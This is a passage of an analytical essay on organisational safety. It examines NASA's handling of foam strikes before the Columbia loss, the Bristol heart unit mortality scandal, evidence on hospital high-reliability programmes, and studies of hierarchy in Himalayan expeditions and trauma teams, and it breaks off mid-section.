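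The foam had a similar history. NASA's design rules said that the tank must not shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. As shuttles kept landing safely, people at NASA came to treat foam strikes as a repair job between flights. By 2003, foam had visibly come off on 65 of the 79 missions for which investigators had pictures. On about one flight in ten, a large piece came from the same part of the tank as the piece that hit Columbia.

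One such piece hit a booster during the launch of Atlantis in October 2002. NASA had classified every similar loss it knew of as an "in-flight anomaly", which it had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers chose a weaker classification and allowed two more launches before the explanation was due. At the review before the first of those launches, a manager argued that foam had not yet caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office put the probability of another loss from that area at 1 per cent, partly by leaving out earlier losses. Ham attended the review and did not object, but during Columbia's flight she wrote that the rationale "was lousy then and still is".

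The Board concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern of Challenger. According to the same NASA history, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that makes this comparison, so it is not independent support for her theory. The classifications and film are solid evidence that NASA's standards slipped. But organisations accept many small departures from their rules without having an accident, and neither study counts these cases, so normalisation of deviance explains the two accidents much better than it could have predicted them.

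Vaughan's point about rules mostly fits Columbia too. Because the October foam loss had received the weaker classification, NASA's rules did not require anyone to discuss it before Columbia's launch. Ham insisted on the official procedure for requesting pictures. But the Mission Management Team met only five times during the flight, although the rules called for daily meetings. Managers also never made the Debris Assessment Team a "Tiger Team", a formal status that would have given it defined duties and put it under their direction.

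### Rank, formal channels and the schedule

Rank discouraged people from pressing their doubts. On 22 January Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal of pictures "bordering on irresponsible" and quoting NASA's own safety posters, which told staff to speak up about anything unsafe. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads. He later said he regretted not speaking up at the managers' meeting. Other engineers told the Board they feared ridicule if they contradicted the prevailing view. Senior safety staff held back too. When a colleague raised the subject of pictures with NASA's highest-ranking safety official, the official said he would leave the matter to the shuttle's managers.

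Formal channels, by contrast, hindered people who did speak. Rocha's team had little contact with the managers running the flight, so he sent its request through his own engineering department. Managers therefore treated it as something engineers would like, not something the flight needed. Hale had phoned the wrong military representative and had not asked Ham first. After the cancellation, a NASA liaison officer thanked the military for its quick response and asked it to ensure that future requests came through the proper channels. Ham later said that the concern never got past some level of engineering management, according to SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference*.

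But managers also used informal channels when it suited them. They repeatedly consulted Calvin Schomburg, a respected tile specialist, who thought the strike was a maintenance matter and saw no need for pictures. He was not an expert in RCC, the wing material that broke, but nobody treated the difference between tiles and RCC as important. Ham and her colleagues could reasonably have believed that they were deferring to expertise.

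The influence of schedule pressure is harder to trace in any one decision. NASA's leaders had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and by December 2002 the programme had no spare time left. Ham was also responsible for preparing the next shuttle launch, which she might have to postpone if the foam strike counted as a serious problem. The Board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned that launch. She also worried that turning Columbia for a photograph would interrupt its experiments. The Board said only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions, and the managers' sincere belief that foam was harmless could explain many of those decisions on its own.

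### Whether this is hindsight

During the flight, the managers were dealing with the foam strike along with a leaking water separator, an overweight shuttle and other problems. Foam had struck many times without destroying a shuttle, and the engineers' own analysis found no threat. If Ham had been right about the foam, few people would remember that she had refused some engineers a photograph. The warning that mattered was easy to pick out once the shuttle had been lost, and Spaceflight Now noted that her critics had the benefit of "20-20 hindsight".

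The objection works against the claim that the managers should have known the wing had a hole in it, but it is much weaker against the criticism that they should have looked. The film reviewers asked for pictures the day after the launch, when nobody knew how the flight would end. On 22 January Austin wrote to Ham that foam could cause the loss of part of the shuttle's structure, and named the RCC panels among the critical areas. NASA had also inspected a shuttle in flight before, in 1988, when debris struck Atlantis and ground controllers had the crew examine it with a camera on its robotic arm. Atlantis came home with 707 marks and a missing tile, and its commander thought a thick aluminium plate under the missing tile might have prevented a disaster. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, but astronauts could have inspected the wing on a spacewalk.

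Furniss reported that the Board's chairman told Congress nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. At the Board's request, NASA later worked out what it could have attempted. If the crew had conserved its supplies, Columbia could have stayed in orbit until 15 February. Technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February to launch and collect the crew. This rescue needed almost everything to go right, and managers would have had to know about the damage before Columbia's seventh day of flight, 22 January, the day NASA cancelled its request for pictures. A makeshift repair in orbit would have been riskier than the rescue.

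### Submarines and an independent authority

The Board used both high-reliability theory and Perrow's normal accident theory to assess NASA, though it thought neither fitted the accident completely. It took the need to combine central and local control from high-reliability theory. NASA had assembled the right engineers to study the foam, but their team had too little connection with the people making decisions. Because of Perrow's theory, the Board also paid attention to the risks that complexity creates, in the organisation as well as in the machine.

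The Board also looked for organisations that managed similar dangers better, including the US Navy's submarine programmes. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep water out and allow it to surface. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. Managers at Naval Reactors, a separate organisation that oversees the Navy's nuclear power plants, ask for minority opinions before they decide. Naval Reactors had also trained more than 5,000 people in the lessons of the Challenger accident, from which the Board thought NASA itself had learned less.

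The main lesson the Board drew from the Navy was that people who set technical requirements should not also be responsible for meeting a schedule. In the shuttle programme, the same managers controlled the requirements, the exceptions to them, the budget and the launch dates. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the requirements, approve any exceptions and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Such an authority could have insisted on treating the October foam loss as an anomaly.

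The comparison has limits, because the Board chose the Navy's programmes for their good records. The programmes also mainly protect the vessel and its reactor, and they could not make the crew of the Greeneville question its captain. Separating safety staff from the schedule does not guarantee that they will use their independence. After Challenger, the presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the Board found that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence.

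### What NASA changed

In its plan for resuming flights, NASA (2004) accepted the Board's findings and promised to carry out the Board's recommendations. It redesigned the tank without the foam ramp that had hit Columbia, added cameras, and arranged for crews to inspect the heat shield in orbit. It also set up an engineering centre to give independent technical advice and a technical authority under its chief engineer, though it later reorganised the technical authority.

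In 2005 an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, found that NASA had fully met twelve of the fifteen recommendations it was supposed to meet before flying again. The three it had not fully met concerned stopping the tank from shedding debris, strengthening the shuttle against impacts, and inspecting and repairing damage in orbit. A critique published by SpaceRef argued that NASA had endorsed the Board's recommendations too quickly, without first comparing them with other ways to reduce risk. When Discovery flew that July, another large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank. It missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped shuttle flights for almost a year.

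Before the next launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both formally opposed flying because other foam on the tank might come loose. In 2003, O'Connor had left the decision about pictures to the shuttle's managers. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled both men. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely. Experts were overruled again, but this time the man who decided knew who objected and why, and the crew had somewhere to go if he was wrong.

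The shuttles flew 22 missions after Columbia, the last in 2011, without losing another crew. But NASA had changed the tank, the inspections and the rescue plans as well as its lines of authority, so this record cannot show how much the change in authority contributed.

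## Hospitals: the Bristol heart unit and the attempt to install high reliability

Unlike NASA's engineers, who had too little information to prove that Columbia's wing was damaged, doctors at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in south-west England had years of figures suggesting that too many babies died after heart surgery there. The operations still went on until 1995. Bristol is one of the best-known hospital cases in high-reliability research. Hospitals have also tried harder than most organisations to acquire the habits of an HRO, so they provide much of the evidence on whether an organisation can do so deliberately.

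### What the figures showed

From 1984 the Infirmary was one of the specialist centres the Department of Health had chosen for open-heart surgery on children under one. A public inquiry chaired by Professor Ian Kennedy heard from 577 witnesses, 238 of them parents, and obtained the medical records of more than 1,800 children. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) concluded that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after such surgery at Bristol than expected at a typical English unit. This is a statistical estimate and does not identify which children would have lived elsewhere. Bristol's death rate for these operations was probably about twice the national rate.

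The inquiry's experts ruled out sicker patients as the explanation for Bristol's high death rate. The rate was still high when they left out the two riskiest kinds of operation. Bristol was short of money, nurses and heart specialists, but so were the other units.

Much of this was visible at the time. The unit's doctors collected figures on deaths, compared them with a national register and circulated annual reports inside the hospital. The BRI Inquiry's *The Expression of Concerns by Individuals and Reaction to Those Concerns*, a chapter of the final report, gives the death rates the doctors had for children under one.

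| Period | Bristol | UK figure available for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (1984–87) |
| 1989/90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (1990) |

The surgeons' own table also gave a death rate of only 12.8 per cent for the calendar year 1990. In a small unit, a few deaths can change the rate a great deal, so an occasional good year is to be expected and easy to mistake for improvement. The doctors knew that a single year meant little, so they combined the figures for several years. By 1989 the combined figures were consistently worse than the national average. But nobody who received the annual reports had a duty to act on them, and the unit stopped producing them after 1989/90 because the doctor responsible no longer had time.

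### The anaesthetist

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Infirmary in September 1988. He noticed that heart operations on children took longer than those he had seen at the Brompton Hospital in London, and that the children spent longer on the bypass machine, which does the work of the heart and lungs during surgery. He worried that this was affecting how many survived.

The obvious person to tell was James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons who did the operations, but that meant complaining to a surgeon about his own work. In August 1990 Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, who ran the local health authority and would soon be the hospital's chief executive. The letter was mainly about a misleading statement in the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust, and Roylance treated it that way, although it also said that the death rate for babies was among the highest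 in the country and that somebody should address it.

Bolsin told the inquiry that Wisheart then called him in and rebuked him for taking the matter to outsiders. Wisheart said this meeting never took place. Another anaesthetist remembered Wisheart being annoyed about the letter when they spoke, but Wisheart did not remember the conversation. In July 1991, Bolsin wrote in the minutes of a meeting that deaths had seemed to be "reaching crisis proportions", and a colleague told him not to circulate the minutes.

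Bolsin and another doctor, Andrew Black, then began gathering their own figures on 233 children. Over the next few years Bolsin spoke to professors, managers and officials. Most were sympathetic, but they told him to keep records, check his data or talk to somebody else. The head of surgery later said he knew very little about heart surgery on children. In July 1994 Bolsin handed an envelope of figures to a Department of Health doctor who was in a taxi on his way to the station. The doctor filed it without looking at the figures, but he wrote to the hospital to ask whether it was dealing with the problem.

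Bolsin did not handle the matter perfectly. He kept the figures from the surgeons because he feared they would stop him collecting more. One of his comparisons contained an error, which he and Black withdrew when somebody pointed it out, and he later apologised to Roylance for it. At a private dinner in April 1994, which a colleague had arranged so that people could air their concerns, neither Bolsin nor the professor of cardiac surgery, Gianni Angelini, said anything when asked. Three days later Wisheart, by then the trust's medical director, told its board that the unit was getting excellent results with children. Wisheart said he did not learn of Bolsin's data until February 1995.

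When the scrub nurse refused to hand over instruments until the surgeon found a missing swab, the surgeon could check her claim by looking. Bolsin, by contrast, had a statistical pattern that reasonable people could dispute. He knew what he had seen in the operating theatre, the surgeons knew more about the difficulty of each case, and neither side was well placed to judge the other's evidence. The hospital needed someone who understood both kinds of evidence and had no stake in the answer.

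Nobody outside the hospital monitored the quality of its surgery. The government's advisory group on specialist services thought that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons did, while the College thought that the advisory group or the trust did. In 1986, when a Welsh professor said that Bristol's surgery ranked last nationally, the group's medical secretary said he could not pursue the complaint because it included no evidence. In 1992 the secretary received Bristol's death rates but did not act on them because nobody had told him that they indicated a problem.

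### The last operation

In January 1995 the other surgeon, Janardan Dhasmana, was due to perform an arterial switch on eighteen-month-old Joshua Loveday. In this operation the surgeon detaches the two main arteries leaving the heart, which are the wrong way round, and reconnects them correctly. Angelini urged Wisheart to stop the operation, and Bolsin alerted the Department of Health. The evening before the operation, nine doctors met and agreed to consider only clinical factors. A cardiologist said that the case was urgent, and everyone accepted that there was no clinical reason to wait. Bolsin still dissented, for what Wisheart remembered as "institutional reasons". Dhasmana operated the next day, and Joshua died.

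The death alone does not prove the decision wrong. Dhasmana had given up the operation on newborn babies, but his results with older children were within the acceptable range. A few weeks later, the first draft of an outside review described him as comparing favourably with the best surgeons elsewhere in the country, and Wisheart as among the higher-risk ones. But the doctors discussed only clinical factors, not whether the unit should be doing such operations while so many of its own staff doubted it. Wisheart also knew that Roylance was considering an independent review and did not tell the others, because he thought it might add to the pressure on Dhasmana.

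For the review, a surgeon and a cardiologist from other hospitals visited for one day. The trust then agreed that complex operations should wait for a new specialist children's surgeon or, if urgent, go to another hospital. Years of conversations inside the hospital had not led to this change. After the new surgeon started in May 1995, death rates fell sharply.

### Cultures of entrapment

The inquiry described the staff as caring and well-motivated people in a "club culture", where a few individuals had too much control. In *Hospitals as cultures of entrapment* (2003), Weick and Sutcliffe tried to explain why such people would continue for years with something that was not working. Their explanation begins with commitment, which is strongest when people have chosen an action freely, others have seen them do it, and it is hard to undo. People then feel they need to justify the action. Colleagues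 repeat the justification until it becomes the accepted view, and everyone looks for signs that it is right. By then they may miss evidence against it or interpret that evidence as further support.

Bristol's doctors had committed themselves very publicly to defending their results. After a critical BBC Wales programme in 1987, both surgeons and two cardiologists wrote to the BBC that their results matched national ones. They told the Royal College of Physicians that they were victims of "a campaign of vilification" and that their results were at least as good as other units'. One of the cardiologists later called this a partial overstatement.

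The doctors attributed the poor results to a few complex operations and to surgeons still being on a learning curve, and they said that things would improve when the new surgeon came or the unit moved to the children's hospital. These explanations were plausible, which made them harder to abandon. But if doctors take a baby's death as a sign that the case was difficult, they stop counting it as evidence about the surgery. Some people also blamed the small number of operations, which gave the team less practice. Bolsin was a party to the dispute, but in *Mortality and volume of cases in paediatric cardiac surgery* he cites a statistical analysis by Spiegelhalter in which low numbers accounted for only 12 to 17 per cent of the excess deaths.

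Entrapment differs from normalisation of deviance, which at NASA meant accepting more and more foam damage despite a written rule against it. Bristol's doctors had no agreed standard for children's heart surgery to depart from. They had compared themselves with other units, but could look for an explanation each time the comparison was unfavourable.

Dhasmana's case does not entirely fit Weick and Sutcliffe's account of justification. He stopped doing the switch operation on newborn babies in September 1992, after five had died. He went to Birmingham to learn from a surgeon with better results, returned for more training in 1993, and then gave up the operation on newborns because he thought he was still missing something. He had committed himself as publicly as Wisheart, but he acted on evidence of failure, at least for one procedure. Power may also explain part of what Weick and Sutcliffe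 attribute to justification. Staff who doubted the results could do little about them once one of the surgeons had become the medical director.

Weick and Sutcliffe relied on the inquiry's findings, so their account is an interpretation of its evidence rather than separate support for it. Comparing Bristol with another unit would test the idea better. In 1989 a report by heart surgeons to the Department of Health identified Bristol and one other unit as having higher death rates than the rest. If that other unit had made similar public commitments but changed course sooner, something besides commitment would have to explain the difference.

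### Measuring the habits

Researchers can test whether mindful groups have fewer accidents only if they measure mindfulness without knowing which groups have had accidents. Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe designed the Safety Organizing Scale (2007) for this purpose. It consists of nine statements about what the nurses on a hospital unit do together, and each nurse rates from 1 to 7 how well each statement describes the unit. One statement is that the nurses talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them. Others are that they know each other's skills, discuss what to look out for when handing over to the next shift, spend time identifying things that must not go wrong, and quickly pool their knowledge when a patient is in crisis. These statements describe behaviour, whereas many surveys of safety culture cover attitudes.

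Vogus and Sutcliffe tested the nine-question survey on 1,685 registered nurses from 125 units in 13 American hospitals. The answers were consistent enough to combine into a single score, which measured something different from commitment to the hospital or trust in the manager. Scores also varied substantially between units, as expected if they reflect how a group works and not just each nurse's outlook. Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months.

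In a second study that year, they surveyed 1,033 nurses and 78 nurse managers on 78 units in ten hospitals. Higher scores were more strongly linked to fewer reported medication errors on units where nurses trusted their manager, and on units that made more use of care pathways, which are standard plans for treating particular conditions. So the habits may work best alongside routines, although people often read the theory as an argument against relying on routines.

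This is better evidence than a case study because it compares many units and counts errors after the survey. But units with higher scores may also have had more staff or easier patients. A bigger problem is that the researchers counted reported errors, and Edmondson's 1996 study of nursing units showed that the number of reports depends partly on how open the staff are. The true benefit is larger than it looks if nurses on high-scoring units are more willing to report errors. But it is smaller, or there may be none, if some nurses rate their own unit generously and also fail to notice or report its mistakes.

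A later study by Vogus and Iacobucci (2016) linked management practices meant to improve reliability with fewer medication errors and falls, according to *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026). The 2016 study also included 1,685 nurses, so it probably used the same survey as the earlier study and should not count as independent confirmation.

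### Rank and psychological safety

The scale measures whether nurses talk about mistakes, but not why they might be afraid to. To speak up, they need what Edmondson calls psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can ask a question, admit an error or object without being punished. A team with psychological safety may argue more, because its members expect to keep their standing afterwards, so the term does not mean comfort or agreement.

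For *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies, all of which were working on projects to improve care. Physicians in these units have more status than nurses, who have more than respiratory therapists, who look after the babies' breathing equipment. Nembhard and Edmondson found that people with higher status generally felt safer speaking up. This is a problem for an organisation that wants early warnings, because nurses and therapists spend more time at the bedside and may notice a change in the baby first.

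The gap was smaller in units with what Nembhard and Edmondson called leader inclusiveness, meaning words and actions by leaders that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. Their measures included whether physicians encouraged nurses to take the initiative and asked other professions for their views. Staff on units with more psychological safety were also more involved in improving care.

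Inclusive leaders have to ask for concerns as well as be willing to hear them. A nurse who has to decide whether her worry justifies interrupting a consultant may keep it to herself, but if he asks what she has noticed, she can answer without presenting it as a challenge. At the Bristol dinner, a senior colleague did ask, but nobody answered. The surgeon in question was sitting at the table, and a single invitation could hardly make up for several years in which raising the subject had brought Bolsin trouble.

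The study surveyed staff at one point in time, so it cannot show whether inclusive physicians make staff more willing to speak or whether physicians ask for more advice where staff already speak freely. All the units had also chosen to take part in improvement work, which a badly led unit might not do. Nembhard and Edmondson measured involvement in improving care, not whether more babies survived.

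### Installing the habits

Hospitals that adopt an HRO programme are trying to create habits that researchers found already in place on an aircraft carrier, and they have no complete example in their own field to copy. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, wrote that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout. Both worked at the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and developed a model for rating a hospital's progress towards high reliability.

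The most thorough early assessment came from the US Veterans Health Administration, which was about to start its own programme in its hospitals. In 2019 its Evidence Synthesis Program found seven studies of health care organisations, mainly children's hospitals, that had introduced HRO principles. The four most comprehensive programmes reported that serious safety events, which are departures from good care that badly harm a patient, fell by between 55 and 100 per cent. Staff usually learned techniques for preventing errors, leaders had their own training, and colleagues coached one another. Hospitals also held short daily safety meetings called huddles, publicised near misses that somebody had caught, and investigated accidents more carefully.

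None of the seven studies compared hospitals that had a programme with hospitals without one over the same period, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. They noted that harm fell further the longer a programme had been running. This could be because the programmes work, or because hospitals were becoming safer for other reasons. Hospitals may also be especially likely to start a programme after an unusually bad year, in which case the next few years would probably look better anyway.

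The programmes also brought in money and people. Nationwide Children's Hospital, in Ohio, increased its quality improvement staff from 8 in 2007 to 33 in 2012, and their budget from $690,000 to $3.3 million. The 25 extra staff might have reduced harm under almost any theory of safety.

Genesis Health System, a hospital group based in Iowa, has one of the longest published records. *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018) reports a "steady drop" in serious safety events over nine years, alongside a rise in recorded safety successes. The seven-part programme included huddles, safety coaches, rounds on which leaders asked about safety, and a "red rule", which in hospitals usually means a rule so important that anyone may stop the work if somebody breaks it.

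Genesis's figures cover nine years, too long for a brief burst of enthusiasm to explain them. But Genesis introduced the seven parts together or in succession, so its figures cannot show which of them helped. It also had no comparison hospital. A Genesis committee judged Genesis's own events, and four of the paper's five authors worked there. Deciding whether a patient's injury came from the illness or from poor care takes judgement, and people who believe in a programme may gradually become more lenient without meaning to. Community Health Systems, a company in Tennessee, reports a fall of 89 per cent since 2013, according to AONL's *Community Health Systems decreases adverse events*. If it also classifies its own events, its figures are open to the same doubt.

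Morales and colleagues summarise a study by Lyren and colleagues (2017) of 32 children's hospitals that worked together for three years. Serious safety events fell by about a third, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 days of patient care, and eight of the nine types of harm the hospitals tracked also became less common. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a drop of this size across 32 hospitals than at one. At the old rate, a single hospital with 100,000 patient-days a year would have about eight serious events, and chance alone would reduce that to five or fewer in more than one year in five. But this study had no control group either, and the hospitals were also introducing specific procedures to prevent infections, falls and other harms. Those procedures could account for much of the improvement without any change in how people dealt with one another.

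Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, compared hospitals in the same network. They invited 95 to rate themselves using the Joint Commission's model and got usable answers from 25. Hospitals with higher scores for safety culture had significantly less harm, while those with higher overall or leadership scores did not. Culture might be the part that matters, but the researchers tested several scores on a small group of volunteers, so one of them could look important by chance.

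### The Veterans Health Administration's own test

The Veterans Health Administration first tried its programme at the Truman hospital in Missouri. Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues (2022), in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care*, evaluated the three-year pilot (2016 to 2018). Reports of less serious events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while reports of near misses that could have caused serious harm fell from 104 to 42. The number of events that caused serious harm did not change significantly. In their discussion, Morales and colleagues count Truman among the successes in reducing serious events, which contradicts their own table of results.

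The fall in near misses is hard to interpret, because the hospital may have become safer or staff may have started to classify the same incidents as less serious. HROs are supposed to welcome reports of near misses, so a fall would be good news only if staff were still reporting all they saw. Truman's scores for safety culture also improved more than the national average, but 232 staff answered the survey in 2016 and 1,138 in 2019, so most of the 2019 respondents had not answered the earlier survey.

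In 2019 the administration began the full programme at 18 hospitals and planned to extend it to the rest. Sawyer and colleagues (2025) compared these 18 with the other 121. Of the eleven studies that Morales and colleagues reviewed, only this one measured hospitals before and after a programme and compared them with hospitals that had not yet had it.

| Outcome | 18 lead hospitals | 121 others |
|---|---|---|
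| Teamwork, change in staff survey score | +4.87 | +4.41 |
| Just culture (fair treatment of people who make mistakes) | +0.32 | −0.60 |
| Openness about errors | +4.95 | +3.25 |
| Trust | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Reports of safety events | Higher | Lower |
| Events causing temporary harm | Slight rise | Fall |
| Events causing death or permanent harm | No significant difference | No significant difference |

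Teamwork scores rose almost as much at hospitals outside the programme as at those in it. Without this comparison, the lead hospitals could have credited the programme with an improvement of nearly five points, though it may have added less than half a point. The earlier studies could not detect this kind of background improvement.

Events that caused temporary harm may have risen partly because staff at the lead hospitals were reporting more of them, so the rise does not mean that the programme hurt patients. Deaths and permanent injuries are a better guide because they are harder to overlook, but they are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. It also followed the hospitals for only a year after the programme's first year, whereas the 2019 evidence brief had found benefits from programmes that ran for several years.

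It seems that a hospital system can get staff to report more and feel somewhat more positive about how it treats mistakes. As with aviation's crew training, it is much harder to show that fewer people are seriously harmed. The administration also counts leaders' safety rounds, and according to *The Role of High Reliability Organization Foundational Practices*, coaches at 27 hospitals saw these increase by 27 per cent. But leaders can easily make more rounds without hearing anything new, particularly if staff have learned not to bring them bad news.

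Reviews of the research reach different conclusions mainly because they use different standards. *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice* (Veazie, Peterson and Bourne, 2022), the journal version of the 2019 brief, found that implementing HRO principles was associated with better outcomes but rated the evidence as low. *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* (Fricke, Galligan and colleagues, 2025), a rapid review for the US government's health care research agency, included only two studies. Morales and colleagues kept eleven studies from 3,305 search results and concluded that HRO principles improve patient safety. However, they did not assess the quality of the studies, and several of the eleven only asked staff for their views or compared hospitals at a single point in time.

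In 2019 the VA Evidence Synthesis Program recommended starting a programme at some hospitals while others waited their turn, so that researchers could compare the two groups. The Veterans Health Administration came close to this in its rollout, but it chose the 18 lead hospitals because they already had better safety records, more committed leaders and more engaged staff. This was a sensible way to start a new programme, but it means that even the best comparison in the field began with hospitals that were probably more likely to improve. Choosing the lead hospitals at random would have made the comparison fairer.

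## Himalayan expeditions and trauma teams: when rank helps and when it harms

Rank made it harder for people at NASA and the Bristol Royal Infirmary to press their doubts, but we cannot tell from two organisations whether a steep hierarchy usually does more harm than good. Researchers need to compare many teams that do similar work but differ in how hierarchical they are. Himalayan expeditions come close, because the work is dangerous, every expedition has much the same goal, and records show who reached the summit and who died.

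### Summits and deaths on 5,104 expeditions

In *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and mortality in high-stakes teams* (2015), Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky used these records to analyse 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 expeditions. The earliest expedition set out in 1905 and the latest in 2012, according to Nestler's post on a mountaineering blog, *f (Expedition Leader) = Authority + Open Ear*.

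The researchers could not watch these teams at work, so they used the climbers' nationality as a stand-in for how hierarchical a team was. IBTimes UK explains the idea using power distance, the extent to which people in a society accept an unequal distribution of power. Where it is high, junior people expect to follow instructions and hesitate to contradict a superior.

Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died. The researchers think both results come from how team members interact. A team whose members readily follow one plan wastes less time and effort on the way up. But a climber who notices that the weather is turning, or that a companion is failing, may not tell a leader who has already decided to go on.

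To check this explanation, the researchers ran an experiment with expert climbers from 27 countries. The climbers expected a team with a hierarchical culture to coordinate better than an egalitarian one, but to have less psychological safety and share less information. Their answers fit the explanation but show only what experienced climbers expect. Nobody measured how well the 5,104 expeditions coordinated or how often their members kept quiet.

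The researchers also ran a more useful check, on people who climbed alone. If hierarchical countries simply produced more determined or more reckless climbers, their solo climbers should also have reached the summit more often and died more often. The researchers found the pattern only in groups. INSEAD, the business school where Swaab worked, presents this as evidence that the effect depends on how people work together. The result does count against some rival explanations, but people who climb alone in the Himalayas are unusual, and there are far fewer of them, which makes a real effect easier to miss.

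### What nationality can and cannot show

A country's average is a poor guide to a particular team, because a leader may be much more domineering, or consult the team much more, than is usual in their country. The 30,000 climbers also provide plenty of data on summits and deaths, but they come from only 56 countries, so there are at most 56 different national scores to compare.

Those countries differ in many other ways, such as how much money their expeditions have and how much mountaineering people can do at home. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for conditions on the mountain, characteristics of the expeditions and countries, attitudes to risk and other cultural values, but adjustment only accounts for differences that someone has measured. Differences between individual climbers also matter. *The collective vs individual nature of mountaineering*, which applies network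 analysis to expedition records, notes that earlier research found age to be a dominant influence on success.

Nationality has also come to mean something different in mountaineering. In *Mountaineering and the Himalayas*, Hansen (2026) describes how large national expeditions, run almost like military operations, gave way to commercial ones. A member of a national team in the 1950s probably shared the leader's language and manners, while a client on a commercial expedition may first meet the guide in Kathmandu.

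Roberto (2015), a management professor who has written about the 1996 deaths on Everest, objects to counting a summit as a success. Many climbers die on the way down, so he thinks success should mean getting back safely. His objection suggests a simpler explanation of the results, which is that members of hierarchical teams may be less likely to turn back. More of them would then reach the summit and more would die, even if they coordinated no better than other teams. The adjustment for attitudes to risk does not rule this out, because a cautious climber may still follow a leader who wants to continue.

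On 10 May 1996, a storm caught two commercial expeditions high on Everest. Five of their members died, including both leaders. Several climbers had continued to the summit after they were supposed to turn round. Neal Beidleman, a junior guide, later told the journalist Jon Krakauer that he knew he ranked third among the guides and had not always spoken up when he should have. His silence fits the researchers' explanation, but the decision to continue so late fits the simpler one equally well.

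In the Association for Psychological Science's *How Hierarchy Can Help Teams Scale New Heights*, Anicich advises teams to keep the coordination that hierarchy provides while encouraging people at every level to contribute. INSEAD reports that the researchers suggest putting nurses in charge of the surgical checklist. This gives a nurse a recognised reason to interrupt a surgeon at a particular moment, while the surgeon remains in charge of the operation.

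### The average effect across 13,914 teams

Hierarchy might have different effects on teams that don't work at 8,000 metres. In *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, Greer, de Jong and colleagues (2018) combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. They found a correlation of −0.08 between hierarchy and performance. The correlation with viability, roughly a team's capacity to go on working together, was −0.11.

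A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. That share is about 0.6 per cent for performance and 1.2 per cent for viability. If teams are divided into a more hierarchical half and a less hierarchical half, and hierarchy and performance both follow a bell curve, about 47 per cent of the more hierarchical teams will perform better than the typical team, compared with about 53 per cent of the others. That difference is too small to notice by watching a few teams, and it would be a poor reason to reorganise one.

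An average near zero can also result from larger effects in opposite directions, so the conditions may matter more than the average. Hierarchy did more harm in teams whose members had different skills and in teams where the ranking could change. Both conditions make conflict more likely, because people with different training may disagree about whose knowledge should count, and people who can gain or lose rank have a reason to compete for it. Greer and colleagues found that hierarchy reduced effectiveness through such conflict.

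They originally reported that changes in membership also made things worse, but they had miscoded one study. After they corrected the error, the result was no longer statistically significant.

Greer and colleagues had predicted that hierarchy would improve performance by improving coordination, especially in complex tasks or tasks where people depend heavily on one another. The data supported none of this. Hierarchy did more good only when the task was ambiguous, perhaps because somebody then has to decide what the team is trying to do.

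This fits poorly with the coordination half of the Himalayan explanation. Both results could hold if following one plan helps unusually much in mountaineering, but Anicich and colleagues did not test that. In the meta-analysis, many correlations between hierarchy and performance could also reflect the effect of performance on hierarchy, since a team that is doing badly may get a stricter boss.

Greer has also studied hierarchy under pressure, with Lisanne van Bunderen and Daan van Knippenberg. She told Walsh (2017), who wrote about their research for Stanford's business school, that a clear hierarchy makes people in real organisations turn on each other when they face an outside threat. These threats include competition from rivals, which can make people worry about their own position. An avalanche or a haemorrhage is different, because nobody on the team can gain much by fighting over rank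 while it lasts.

### One resuscitation

Teams of doctors who treat severe injuries seem likely to suffer from hierarchy, because their members differ widely in skill and rank and some have never worked together before. Klein, Ziegert and colleagues studied such teams in *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), at a centre that treats more than 7,000 patients a year. They call it City Trauma Center, but Knowledge at Wharton, the online journal of Klein's business school, identifies it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. The US Army paid for the research to learn how to lead teams in fast-moving, stressful situations.

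A trauma team forms when a patient arrives and usually lasts between 15 minutes and an hour. Three of its members can lead it. The attending surgeon is a senior member of staff. The fellow has finished specialist training and is spending another year at the centre. The admitting resident is a doctor still in training, who may have joined a few days earlier and will leave within a month or two. When the researchers asked people who the leader was, most named all three, while others named one or two.

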